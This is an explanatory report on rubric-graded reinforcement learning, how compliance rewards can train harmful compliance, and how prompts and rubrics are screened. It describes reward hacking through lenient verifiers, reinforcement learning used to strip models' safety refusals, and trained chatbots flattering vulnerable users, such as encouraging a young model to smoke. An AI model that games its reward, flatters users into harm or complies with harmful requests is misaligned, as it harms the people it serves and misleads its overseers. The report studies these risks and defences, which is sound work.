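# Rubric-graded compliance training: its misuse risk, safety filtering, and safety rubrics held out of reinforcement learning

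## How a rubric becomes a training reward

In rubric-graded reinforcement learning, a second model scores a language model's answers against a written checklist, and the scores determine how the first model changes. Developers apply it after the long initial phase in which a model learns to continue text from books, code and web pages. By then the model can write, and the remaining training shapes how it behaves with people, such as whether it keeps to a word limit, covers what a doctor would cover, or still follows an instruction from six turns earlier. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update to the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

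In this report, the *policy* is the model being trained. A *rollout* is one answer, or one sequence of actions, that the policy produces during training and receives a score for. The *rubric* is a checklist of written criteria, each with a weight. The *verifier* is the model that reads a rollout and determines which criteria it meets.

The policy learns whatever the rubric rewards. If every criterion concerns whether the answer carried out the instruction, the result is a *compliance reward*, under which carrying out a harmful instruction can score as high as carrying out a harmless one. Developers can respond by screening prompts and rubrics before training, by adding criteria about harm to the reward, or by holding some of those criteria out of the reward and using them as an independent check on the trained model. How well any of these works depends on how training combines the criteria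 into a score and uses that score to update the policy.

### Tasks without an answer key

A short program can score answers to some tasks, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known result or by running code against its tests. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, credit it with much of the recent progress on tasks that a machine can check. No comparable program exists for clinical advice, scientific explanation or creative writing.

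The older solution was a reward model, a separate model that the developer trains on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that this takes many comparisons and that the resulting models rely on surface features such as length and formatting. A reward model also gives a single number without reasons, while a rubric breaks the same judgement into small questions that a verifier can answer yes or no. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a mathematical answer key is also a rubric, with one criterion.

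*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, gives a typical example. A user wants hiking suggestions for the Ozarks, and an expert has turned the request into seven questions. To pass them all, a response must recommend five to eight hikes, put each trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header, and follow it with one to three brief paragraphs. It must also order the hikes from shortest to longest, end each section with the time in the prescribed format, and replace two trails from the previous turn. An annotator passed one answer on six questions and failed it on the header question because its headers were bold but neither italic nor underlined.

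None of the seven questions is about whether the walking times are accurate or the trails are safe in winter, because He and colleagues wanted criteria that break down the user's instructions. They also tried to avoid prompts that overlapped with other abilities, such as factual accuracy.

Rubrics came from education, and language-model researchers first used them to evaluate finished models, according to a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. The largest early effort it describes is HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. In mid-2025 two groups used checklists as the training signal. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions and reported a relative gain of up to 31 percent on HealthBench over training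 in which the verifier only gave each answer a mark out of ten. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions and improved their model on all five benchmarks they tried. In November, *AdvancedIF* reported a rise from 51.4 to 58.1 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the paper's own benchmark.

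A year later Rezaei and colleagues described rubric training as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. They too work at Scale AI, which sells training data and has an interest in the method, so the more useful evidence comes from model developers. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four large Chinese model families (Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4). The DeepSeek report mentions rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify, and the GLM-5 report lists criteria for chat and role-play, including creativity and consistency over long dialogues. Shan and Shao add that developers often document these practices only in part. Frontier developers clearly use the method, but it is unknown how much of their training it makes up.

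### From checklist to score

An invented prompt asks for a summary of the attached tenancy agreement for the tenant in exactly five bullet points. Its rubric has four criteria: the answer states the notice period (weight 4), has exactly five bullet points (weight 2), explains the deposit in plain words (weight 2), and mentions a clause that the agreement does not contain (weight −2). The last weight is negative because the criterion describes a fault.

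The policy writes several rollouts for this one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used sixteen; four are enough to show the arithmetic. The verifier receives the prompt, a rollout and the rubric, and returns a yes or a no for each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula that turns these verdicts into a reward:

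$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is the sum of the absolute weights of the desired properties a rollout has and the faults it avoids, divided by the sum of all absolute weights. This division keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and makes rewards comparable between a prompt with four criteria and one with twenty.

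| Rollout | Notice period (4) | Five bullets (2) | Deposit explained (2) | Invented clause (−2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | (4 + 2 + 2) / 10 = 0.8 |
| B | yes | no | no | no | (4 + 2) / 10 = 0.6 |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes | (4 + 2) / 10 = 0.6 |
| D | no | yes | no | no | (2 + 2) / 10 = 0.4 |

Rollouts B and C tie, although one has the wrong number of bullet points and the other misinforms the tenant about the contract. The verifier graded both correctly. They tie because whoever chose the weights, perhaps without noticing, penalized the two failings equally.

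Negative weights are less common in practice than the formula suggests. All the weights in the data of Mahmoud and colleagues are positive. Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults as things the response avoids ("the response avoids misinformation") and give them a positive weight, which comes to the same sum. They give each criterion one of four labels, with hand-set weights of 1.0 for essential points, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important points and 0.3 for optional ones. They also tried giving the verifier the whole rubric and having it produce a single overall score. This did better overall than the fixed sum, but made it harder to see which criterion earned the reward.

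He et al. gave no partial credit. Their reward is 1 if the rollout meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so the hiking answer, which met six of seven, would get 0. This reward scored 58.1 percent on their benchmark, against 53.6 for a reward equal to the fraction of criteria met. They suggest that partial credit lets the policy get rewarded for meeting only some of the criteria, and that it may also pass on more of the verifier's errors. They report 55.7 for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the three category scores behind that figure average only 52.8. The comparison therefore shows that the strict reward helped in this one set-up, but it is weak evidence about mixing the two rewards.

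### From score to update

A reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so training needs a baseline. The standard earlier method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network to predict the policy's expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced that network with the average reward of all the answers to the same question, including the one being scored, and named the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO reduces the sets of model weights in memory from three to two.

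The quantity that drives the update is the *advantage*. For rollout $i$ with score $s_i$,

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The four summaries scored 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.6, and they lie 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2 away from it. The average of the squared distances is 0.02, whose square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.141. Dividing gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

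The update then makes the words in rollout A more probable and the words in rollout D less probable. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026), every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. The method also uses a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set range in one update, and a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy of itself.

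Every sentence in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update can't directly distinguish the sentences that raised the score from those that lowered it. Rollout A failed to explain the deposit, and the update reinforces that failure along with the rest of the answer. These errors should partly cancel over many prompts and rollouts, but Rezaei and colleagues count this imprecise credit assignment among the main weaknesses of rubric training.

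The advantage also depends only on how a rollout's score compares with the others in its group. Scores of 0.48, 0.46, 0.46 and 0.44 produce the same four advantages as before, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small gaps up to the size of large ones. The update can therefore reinforce a poor rollout if it scores above the group's average.

If all four summaries score 0.6, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward then has no effect on the policy. Kim and colleagues trace such ties to prompts that are too easy for the current policy, so that every rollout succeeds, or too hard, so that every rollout fails. They had a model detect these prompts and add a further requirement to them, which raised the average over three benchmarks from 50.5 to 52.0. The scoring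 rule can also cause ties. Under the all-or-nothing reward of He and colleagues, all four summaries above would score zero because none of them explained the deposit.

Two answers that meet the same criteria get the same reward, even if one of them also contains dangerous advice that no criterion covers. Training therefore doesn't favor the safer answer.

Rubric methods can use direct preference optimization instead of GRPO. Viswanathan and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt, scored both against the checklist and trained the policy to favour the higher-scoring one. This method also needs contrast between the answers, so they kept only the 40 percent of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one criterion.

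### Who supplies the prompts, the rubric and the verifier

Whoever sets up the training determines what the policy learns to do by choosing the training prompts, the rubric's criteria and weights, and the model that grades the responses.

At Meta, He and colleagues had annotators at Surge, an outside vendor, write the training prompts. Experts wrote several thousand rubrics for a separate set of prompts, and the researchers trained a version of Llama 4 Maverick on them to write the rubrics used in the reward. The trained model's criteria matched the experts' with an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the untrained version. A score of 1 would mean that it missed none of the experts' criteria and added none of its own. The verifier was another copy of the same model, trained on human verdicts. Training raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.52 to 0.73, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini.

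An open-source project can work with far fewer resources. Kim and colleagues drew 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used one freely available model, Qwen3-8B, both to write the rubrics and to act as verifier. Other projects don't need to write rubrics, because Gunjal and colleagues have published two sets of about 20,000 prompts each, with rubrics attached. The computing demands are also modest. Viswanathan and colleagues trained each of their models in about three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, although grading the answers beforehand was more demanding.

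In each of these projects, a model wrote most or all of the rubrics used in training, with good reason. In one comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained on rubrics that another model wrote using a reference answer scored 35.9 percent on a HealthBench subset, compared with 34.8 percent when trained on physicians' own rubrics and 32.0 percent when trained on rubrics written by a model without a reference answer. But at seven to twenty criteria per prompt, a set of 20,000 prompts has at least 140,000 criteria, which is probably too many for anyone to read. A badly chosen criterion can therefore enter the reward without anyone approving it.

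Cost matters most in the choice of verifier. With sixteen rollouts per prompt and five passes through the data, Rezaei and colleagues count 80 verifier calls for every prompt, or about a million for a medical set of 12,519 prompts. That favours cheap verifiers, which make more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with the majority vote of three frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria in both medicine and science. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used as their verifier, agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science. It mostly erred by giving undeserved credit. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8 percent of all criteria and wrongly withheld credit on 4.4 percent. A policy can learn to collect undeserved credit, which is one route to *reward hacking*, a rise in the score without the quality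 it was meant to measure.

The third setting is a training service, in which a customer pays a company to train a model on the company's machines. None of these studies describes one, so the division of labour given here is inferred. In the simplest arrangement, the customer supplies the prompts and the rubric, and the company supplies the policy, the verifier and the hardware. The customer then decides what the reward favours, and the company finds out only if it inspects the prompts and rubric. The company could instead reserve part of the rubric for its own criteria. The reward would then add up both sets of criteria, and their relative weights would determine how much each set counted.

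## How a reward for compliance can train harmful compliance

A refusal scores badly on almost any rubric about following instructions. If the policy declined to summarize the tenancy agreement from the earlier example, it would earn nothing for the notice period, the five bullet points or the deposit. It would get only the 0.2 for not inventing a clause, half the reward of the worst of the four summaries. That low score is appropriate, because a model that refuses to summarize a lease doesn't help the tenant. But suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten an elderly tenant into moving out. The rubric could list the letter's length, its tone and the threats the landlord wants in it. A letter with all of these would score 1, and a refusal would score 0 or close to it.

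A compliance reward therefore can't teach the policy which instructions to refuse. What the policy learns depends on the training prompts and criteria. Training on harmless prompts teaches useful skills and may also remove needless refusals, which is a reasonable goal for developers. But the same reward, verifier and update rule will teach the policy to do harm competently if the prompts are harmful.

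### From InstructGPT to LLM-as-a-Tutor

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described this problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors to compare answers, trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to train GPT-3. The resulting models followed instructions more reliably, including harmful ones. They produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more than GPT-3 models of the same size when prompted to be as biased as possible. Ouyang and colleagues call this readiness to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

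They also deliberately let the models give harmful or dishonest answers on request, because whether a text does harm depends on how it is used. Toxic sentences, for example, can be useful as extra training data. They said the same techniques could teach a model to refuse some instructions, and they planned to explore this. But they acknowledged that a model that better follows its user's intentions is also easier to misuse, for instance to write convincing misinformation or abuse.

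In July 2026, Kim and colleagues gave much the same warning in the impact statement of LLM-as-a-Tutor, the method described earlier that makes easy prompts harder. They write that a procedure that strengthens compliance with arbitrary instructions can equally strengthen compliance with harmful ones if the prompts or rubrics are aimed at something undesirable.

Human judgement is less of a safeguard against rewarding harmful compliance now than it was in 2022. A contractor comparing two answers for OpenAI then could prefer the less repellent one without being told to look for harm, and the reward model would learn some of that preference. In LLM-as-a-Tutor, a single model writes the rubrics, grades the answers and adds new demands, and its grades cover only what the rubric lists.

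### A training loop that adds demands

The loop runs at the start of each pass through the training prompts. The second model, which Kim and colleagues call the tutor, reads a prompt and two rollouts from the current policy. If it judges that the rollouts are equally good, take the same approach and have no meaningful weaknesses, the prompt has become too easy. The tutor then adds one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. The method rescales the criteria's weights to sum to one again, and GRPO training continues with the longer prompt. The original wording and criteria stay in place, so later passes can only add demands.

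In one example, an employer wants a friendly email that welcomes an employee back after her daughter's illness and explains that absences of more than two days require a doctor's note. Every rollout scored 100 out of 100, so the model could learn nothing from the prompt. The tutor then added a requirement that the email name the specific company policy. The average score on the original criteria fell to 92.5, and the rollouts' scores now differed enough for GRPO to use.

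However, the employer never named the policy, so a model could meet the new requirement only by inventing a name or leaving a gap. The rollout that the paper presents as a success contains a placeholder in square brackets. This does no harm here, but it shows that the loop can require something the model has no proper way to supply.

Kim and colleagues had two other models rate the added demands for compatibility with earlier demands, factual grounding, verifiability and preservation of the user's intent. More than 98 percent passed on compatibility and more than 96 percent on intent, whichever model served as tutor. None of the four ratings measures harm, so if the original request is harmful, an added demand that preserves the user's intent also preserves the harm and still passes.

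The loop was not run on harmful prompts, so its effect there has to be inferred. It probably wouldn't break down refusals by itself. The tutor might well classify a refusal as a weakness and leave the prompt unchanged, and even if it added a demand, the request would be no easier to fulfil. But if a policy already complied, each pass could ask for a more specific harmful answer and reward the policy for providing one. The tutor also adds demands more often for stronger policies. On the first pass, it added them to 8.1 percent of prompts for a policy with 0.6 billion parameters and to 40.5 percent for one with 4 billion.

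As precautions, Kim and colleagues used a public collection of prompts and rubrics about general quality and released none of the models they trained. They did publish their code, and they leave it to users of the method to ensure that the prompts and the tutor suit the purpose.

### One lapse in eight

Suppose the policy generates eight answers to a harmful request, of which seven refuse and one complies. The complying answer gets a reward of 1 and each refusal gets 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.331, so the complying answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each refusal about −0.38. The update makes the words of the complying answer much more probable and the words of each refusal slightly less probable.

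When scores are either 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on $p$, the share of rollouts that comply:

$$A_{\text{comply}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{refuse}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Rollouts that comply, out of eight | Advantage of each complying answer | Advantage of each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
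| 8 | 0 | none |

GRPO reinforces each lapse more strongly when lapses are rarer. In a group of eight rollouts, the advantages of the complying answers add up to 2.65 when only one answer complies and to 4, the maximum, when half do. A single lapse therefore produces about two thirds of the strongest total push toward compliance that a group can give. Later, when seven of the eight comply, the last refusal gets a large negative advantage.

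If all eight rollouts refuse, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. But if the model complies in one answer out of a hundred, about 8 percent of its groups of eight will contain a compliant answer, which the reward can then reinforce.

Partial credit weakens this protection. With their graded reward, Kim and colleagues found that all eight rollouts tied exactly on only 91 of 3,891 prompts (2.34 percent), and on 84 of those every rollout had full marks. These were ordinary prompts, so the share among refused ones could be quite different. But refusals can also differ in score. One might offer some general information that meets a minor criterion and score 0.1 while the other seven score 0. The advantages are then the same +2.65 and −0.38, because GRPO scales small gaps up to the size of large ones. Training would favour the refusal that gives a little of what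 the user asked for, which could be a better way of declining or a first step toward complying.

### Deliberate misuse

Someone may deliberately use reinforcement learning to remove a model's refusals. A developer may also train harmful compliance unintentionally, by using unfiltered prompts, some of them harmful, or by adopting someone else's rubric or training environment (a set of simulated situations with its own scoring) without knowing what it rewards. The evidence is strongest for deliberate misuse.

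In February 2026 Microsoft reported on its security blog that GRPO, a training method developers commonly use to make models more helpful and better behaved, had reliably removed the safety alignment of 15 language models. The models came from six developers and had between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The training rewarded compliance and needed very little data. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the only model with a published breakdown, vulnerability rose in every harm category of a public benchmark, including categories that the training didn't cover.

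This spread suggests that the models became less inclined to refuse in general, not just more willing to fulfil one kind of request. Microsoft found that such shifts need not make a model less useful, so a developer who tests only for capability could miss them. The company still says that safety training meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments. It advises teams that adapt a model to run safety evaluations alongside the usual capability tests.

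An attacker could also use supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate a set of written answers. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) compared the two methods on three models, using the same harmful requests and similar computing resources. It ran supervised training at three strengths. The table gives results for two of the models, in percent. Of the supervised runs, it shows the one that produced the most unsafe answers on one benchmark of harmful requests and the one that kept the most mathematical ability.

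| Model and training | Unsafe answers | School mathematics | Harmful tasks needing expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unaltered | 5.8 | 89.4 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, most unsafe run | 68.1 | 49.4 | 11.8 |
| Supervised, ablest run | 30.0 | 87.6 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6 | 89.2 | 65.3 |
| Ministral-8B, unaltered | 20.1 | 73.0 | 14.6 |
| Supervised, most unsafe run | 70.9 | 43.2 | 25.2 |
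| Supervised, ablest run | 69.0 | 74.2 | 29.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 75.0 | 50.1 |

Supervised training could not make the Qwen model compliant while keeping it capable, but reinforcement learning could. Feng and colleagues present this as a general rule, though their Ministral figures support it less well. One supervised run on Ministral produced almost as many unsafe answers as the worst supervised run, with no loss in school mathematics and only small losses in harder mathematics and general knowledge. Reinforcement learning still damaged safety more than supervised training did on both models.

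The unaltered models score low in the last column probably because they refuse many of the questions, so much of the rise may reflect knowledge they already had. Even so, the models trained by reinforcement learning gave more correct answers than any of the supervised models, including those that gave unsafe answers to most of the harmful requests. This may be because reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it generated itself, while supervised training makes it imitate text from another source, which disrupts more of its existing knowledge.

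Feng and colleagues also developed a defence based on the case where all eight rollouts refuse. GRPO relies on differences between rollouts, so they train the model in advance to respond to harmful requests with almost no variation. An attacker then gets near-identical refusals and has nothing to reinforce. In case some variation returns, they also mix random noise into the probabilities of unlikely words. Training that raises those probabilities also amplifies the noise, so the model produces gibberish instead of competent harmful answers.

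After attacks with four reinforcement learning algorithms, the three protected models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 2 percent of harmful requests, compared with 43 to 86 percent for unprotected models. Four earlier defences, all designed against supervised training, left more than a quarter of answers unsafe in every case. The protection reduced ordinary ability only slightly. On a general knowledge test, the protected Qwen model scored 56.1 percent, down from 57.2.

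The protection weakened when the attack used requests unlike those in the defensive training, and about 14 percent of answers were then unsafe. The defence also cannot protect open models already in circulation, because the developer has to build it in before releasing the weights and cannot change copies that other people hold.

### Unfiltered prompts and borrowed environments

There is less direct evidence about accidents. Kim and colleagues describe their 4,000 prompts as non-adversarial, and the only filtering they mention removed six prompts for their length. Suppose one percent of such a collection, or 40 prompts, were harmful, and the policy complied in one of every hundred answers to harmful requests. Three passes with eight rollouts per prompt would produce 120 groups for these prompts. About nine of those groups would contain a compliant answer, which would get a large advantage.

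We don't know whether nine groups out of 12,000 would noticeably weaken a model's refusals. Microsoft's result shows that a small amount of harmful training can have a large effect when the model trains on nothing else. Thousands of harmless prompts might dilute that effect, or they might leave it intact, since rewarding compliance on harmless prompts doesn't train the policy to go back to refusing harmful ones.

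*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, April 2026) comes closer to showing how an accident could happen. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using another model's estimate of how satisfied a simulated user would be as the reward. Half the users wanted approval for a short-sighted choice, and the other half were open to better advice.

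The study's reward has the same flaw as a compliance reward, though it is not quite one. Plain refusals and words of caution lowered the score in all three environments. But the reward did not force the policy to do harm. In the two personal-advice environments, for instance, the policy could also raise its score by asking the user questions.

In the first environment, the model was a life coach for people with problems such as substance abuse. In the second, it was a general assistant, and users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time. The third was about politics, where the harmful behaviour was echoing the user's views. In one example from the second environment, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin. The chatbot praises the idea and encourages her to start. When a tired new parent asks about smoking and wants healthy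 ways to cope with stress, the same chatbot suggests relaxation techniques and talking to a healthcare provider.

To measure this difference, Eshuijs and colleagues had a separate model rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings for the two kinds of user. They repeated every training run three times. They also rated 150 answers themselves, without seeing the model's ratings, and its ratings matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched one another's.

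Larger models did less harm in one environment and more in the other two. The rank correlation between a model's size and its largest harm gap (−1 or +1 would be a perfect ordering) was −0.84 for the life coach, +0.81 for the general assistant and +0.72 for politics. To find out why the life coach and the general assistant gave opposite results despite being similar advice settings, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general assistant step by step. Larger models were no longer more harmful once the assistant was told it was a therapist. When the researchers also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between users, the pattern came close to that of the life coach. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings, but are also better at detecting from a user's tone that the user wants approval, and at exploiting that desire.

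They attribute the protection in the life-coach setting to earlier safety training. Two models of about 7 billion parameters with no chat or safety training became about as harmful there as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size did little or no harm, so size alone does not protect a model. But this comparison can't separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of chat training, and it includes only two models without such training.

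The protection was also hard to assess in advance. Three Qwen chat models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all started with no harm gap. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no gap for the first half of training, but its gap then rose sharply and ended above those of two even smaller models. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues tried did not predict which models would become harmful. The clearest exception was a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which predicted the result well for the general assistant but poorly for the life coach.

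GRPO is an *on-policy* method, meaning the policy learns only from its own answers. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that this acts as a buffer, because a safety-trained model seldom produces the harmful answers that the reward could reinforce, with the eight refusals above as the extreme case. They also argue that training on answers from elsewhere would bypass the buffer, but they did not test this. Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using rewards for harm and found that on-policy training did more damage.

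The two results are consistent if the buffer depends on which answers receive reward. In the life-coach setting, a model could score well with safe answers, and the larger models largely did so. When only harmful answers receive reward, the policy can't raise its score with safe answers, and training reinforces every lapse. A rubric made up entirely of compliance criteria creates this situation whenever the prompt is harmful.

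All of this evidence comes from simulated users and older models. Eshuijs and colleagues checked the model that supplied the reward against a second model, and the two agreed poorly. Nobody has shown that the reversal with model size holds for much larger models.

The results still matter to a developer who takes over someone else's environment. Telling the model that it is a therapist changes which models become harmful. That instruction is in the environment's set-up rather than the rubric, so a developer who read only the rubric would miss the problem.

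In a training service, the customer supplies the rubric and the company runs the training. Feng and colleagues name OpenAI, Amazon and the AI company Thinking Machines as providers of reinforcement learning for customers. A harmful rubric sent to such a service could be an attack or a mistake, and the company may not be able to tell which.

### What rubrics add to the risk

In the impact statement of *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) grant that better compliance could help people produce undesirable content, but say the risk is not specific to their method and applies to alignment work in general. Their method trains a model to write a rubric for itself before it answers, then rewards the answer for how well it meets both that rubric and one from a dataset. This raised the average score on three instruction-following benchmarks by 3.87 points over ordinary rubric training.

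This risk can arise without rubrics. InstructGPT had the problem and used none, and the reward that Feng and colleagues used came from a model trained to recognize harmful answers. The most detailed evidence about deliberate misuse therefore concerns reinforcement learning in general, not rubrics in particular. The risk could still be larger with some methods than with others, and Yu and colleagues report a result that bears on this.

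The researchers tested how useful their model's rubrics were to another model choosing the best of several answers. Reinforcement learning against the dataset's rubrics improved those choices in four categories, including factual accuracy and mathematics. In the fifth, safety, accuracy fell from 66.2 to 59.3 percent, the same level as before the researchers trained their model. This single comparison measures the quality of rubrics, not how often the model complies with harmful requests. Still, it suggests that a model can get better at working out what an instruction requires while the rubrics it writes become less useful for judging safety.

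Supervised training is enough for an attacker who only wants a model to stop refusing, as the Ministral results show. Reinforcement learning still adds to the risk because it gives an attacker a more capable model and needs no written harmful answers to imitate, so it helps most where the attacker lacks the expertise to write them. According to Feng and colleagues, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to find out how harmful its GPT-OSS models could become, which suggests that it did not consider supervised training a sufficient test. The fact that attackers can use supervised training also doesn't reduce the risk that a developer using reinforcement learning will train a model to do harm by mistake.

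A rubric mainly makes the reward more precise than a general score for harmfulness or helpfulness. It can list point by point what a good answer must contain, even in subjects where no program could check the answer, and partial credit then leads the policy from a vague answer to a complete one. These advantages are why medicine and science use rubrics, and they should apply equally to harmful tasks, although none of these studies compares a rubric with a cruder reward on such tasks.

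Rubrics can also help prevent harm because a person or a classifier can read them before training starts, whereas a reward model's preferences are buried in billions of parameters. But in some newer methods, part of the rubric is written after training starts. In Kim and colleagues' method, a tutor adds criteria between passes. In the best version of Yu and colleagues' method, criteria that the policy writes during training carry half the weight in the reward, and the only direct check on them is that they are in the right format and number roughly ten.

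## Safety screening of prompts, rubrics and reward functions

A compliance reward trains harmful behaviour only when the prompts or criteria call for it, so the obvious first defence is to find harmful prompts and criteria before training starts. A *safety filter* is any classifier or review step that removes or flags harmful prompts, rubrics or reward functions. Developers can filter their own data to prevent accidents, and a company that sells training can filter what its customers submit. However, some services let customers keep their reward functions private, so the company cannot screen them.

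### Prompts

Most prompt filters are language models. A *guard model*, such as Meta's Llama Guard, takes a prompt and a list of harmful categories and classifies whether the prompt falls into one of them. The developer can also use the probability the model assigns to its classification to set the threshold at which a prompt counts as harmful.

The filter's *recall* is the share of harmful prompts it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

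Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts, of which 1 percent are harmful, and a filter with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. (These rates are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic, not measurements of a particular guard model.) The filter catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and misses 100. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged prompts are harmful, or about 15 percent. In general, if $h$ is the harmful share of the collection, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

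$$\text{harmful share of flagged prompts} = \frac{r\,h}{r\,h + f\,(1-h)}$$

| Harmful share of 100,000 prompts | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful share of flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

A filter that looks excellent on a test set where half the prompts are harmful looks poor on a realistic collection. To interpret a guard model's reported accuracy, a developer therefore needs to know what share of the test prompts was harmful.

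The simplest policy is to delete everything the filter flags. This removes 5 percent of the harmless prompts and leaves 94,150 prompts, of which about 0.1 percent are harmful. A person could instead check the flagged prompts, but at one a minute this would take almost 98 hours, and roughly six out of seven would be harmless. A slower, more accurate model could do much of that checking. Neither check would catch the 100 harmful prompts that the filter didn't flag.

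Small amounts of harmful data can do a lot of damage, so a remainder of 0.1 percent may still matter. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief, reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat answer most harmful prompts. Those models are old, and neither this fine-tuning nor Microsoft's attack on 15 models mixed in harmless data. The remainder should have a weaker effect when mixed with 94,050 harmless prompts, but it is hard to say how much weaker.

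At the rates assumed earlier (eight rollouts per prompt, one answer in a hundred complying), about 8 of the 100 harmful prompts the filter misses will produce at least one compliant answer for GRPO to reinforce on each pass. Without the filter, about 77 of the 1,000 harmful prompts would.

That estimate assumes the policy refuses the missed prompts as reliably as the others, which is doubtful. A prompt that a guard model misclassifies as harmless may also get past the policy's refusals, since both are language models trained on similar text. If the policy complied with the missed prompts in one of four answers, 90 of the 100 would yield at least one compliant answer on each pass, more than the 77 expected from the whole unfiltered set. A filter's recall can therefore overstate how much it protects the policy.

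### Rubrics

A prompt filter can't catch harm that appears only in the rubric. A landlord's prompt might ask only for a letter about the end of a tenancy, which contains nothing for a guard model to flag. The rubric might then award four points for hinting that the tenant's belongings could disappear if she stays.

A filter also needs the prompt to determine whether a criterion is safe. "States the exact quantities and the temperature" is a sensible criterion for a bread recipe but a dangerous one for an explosive. The filter therefore has to assess the prompt and the rubric together, based on what an answer with full marks would contain.

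The safety classifier also has to check each criterion's weight. Under the formula given earlier, a criterion with a negative weight rewards the policy for avoiding whatever the criterion describes. For example, giving "The letter tells the tenant where to get legal advice" a weight of −2 rewards the policy for leaving that advice out. A classifier given only the wording would approve this criterion because it looks like a safeguard.

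Judging the whole rubric at once also reduces false alarms. If a classifier read each criterion separately, wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless criteria and made its errors independently, it would flag at least one criterion in about 40 percent of harmless ten-criterion rubrics ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$).

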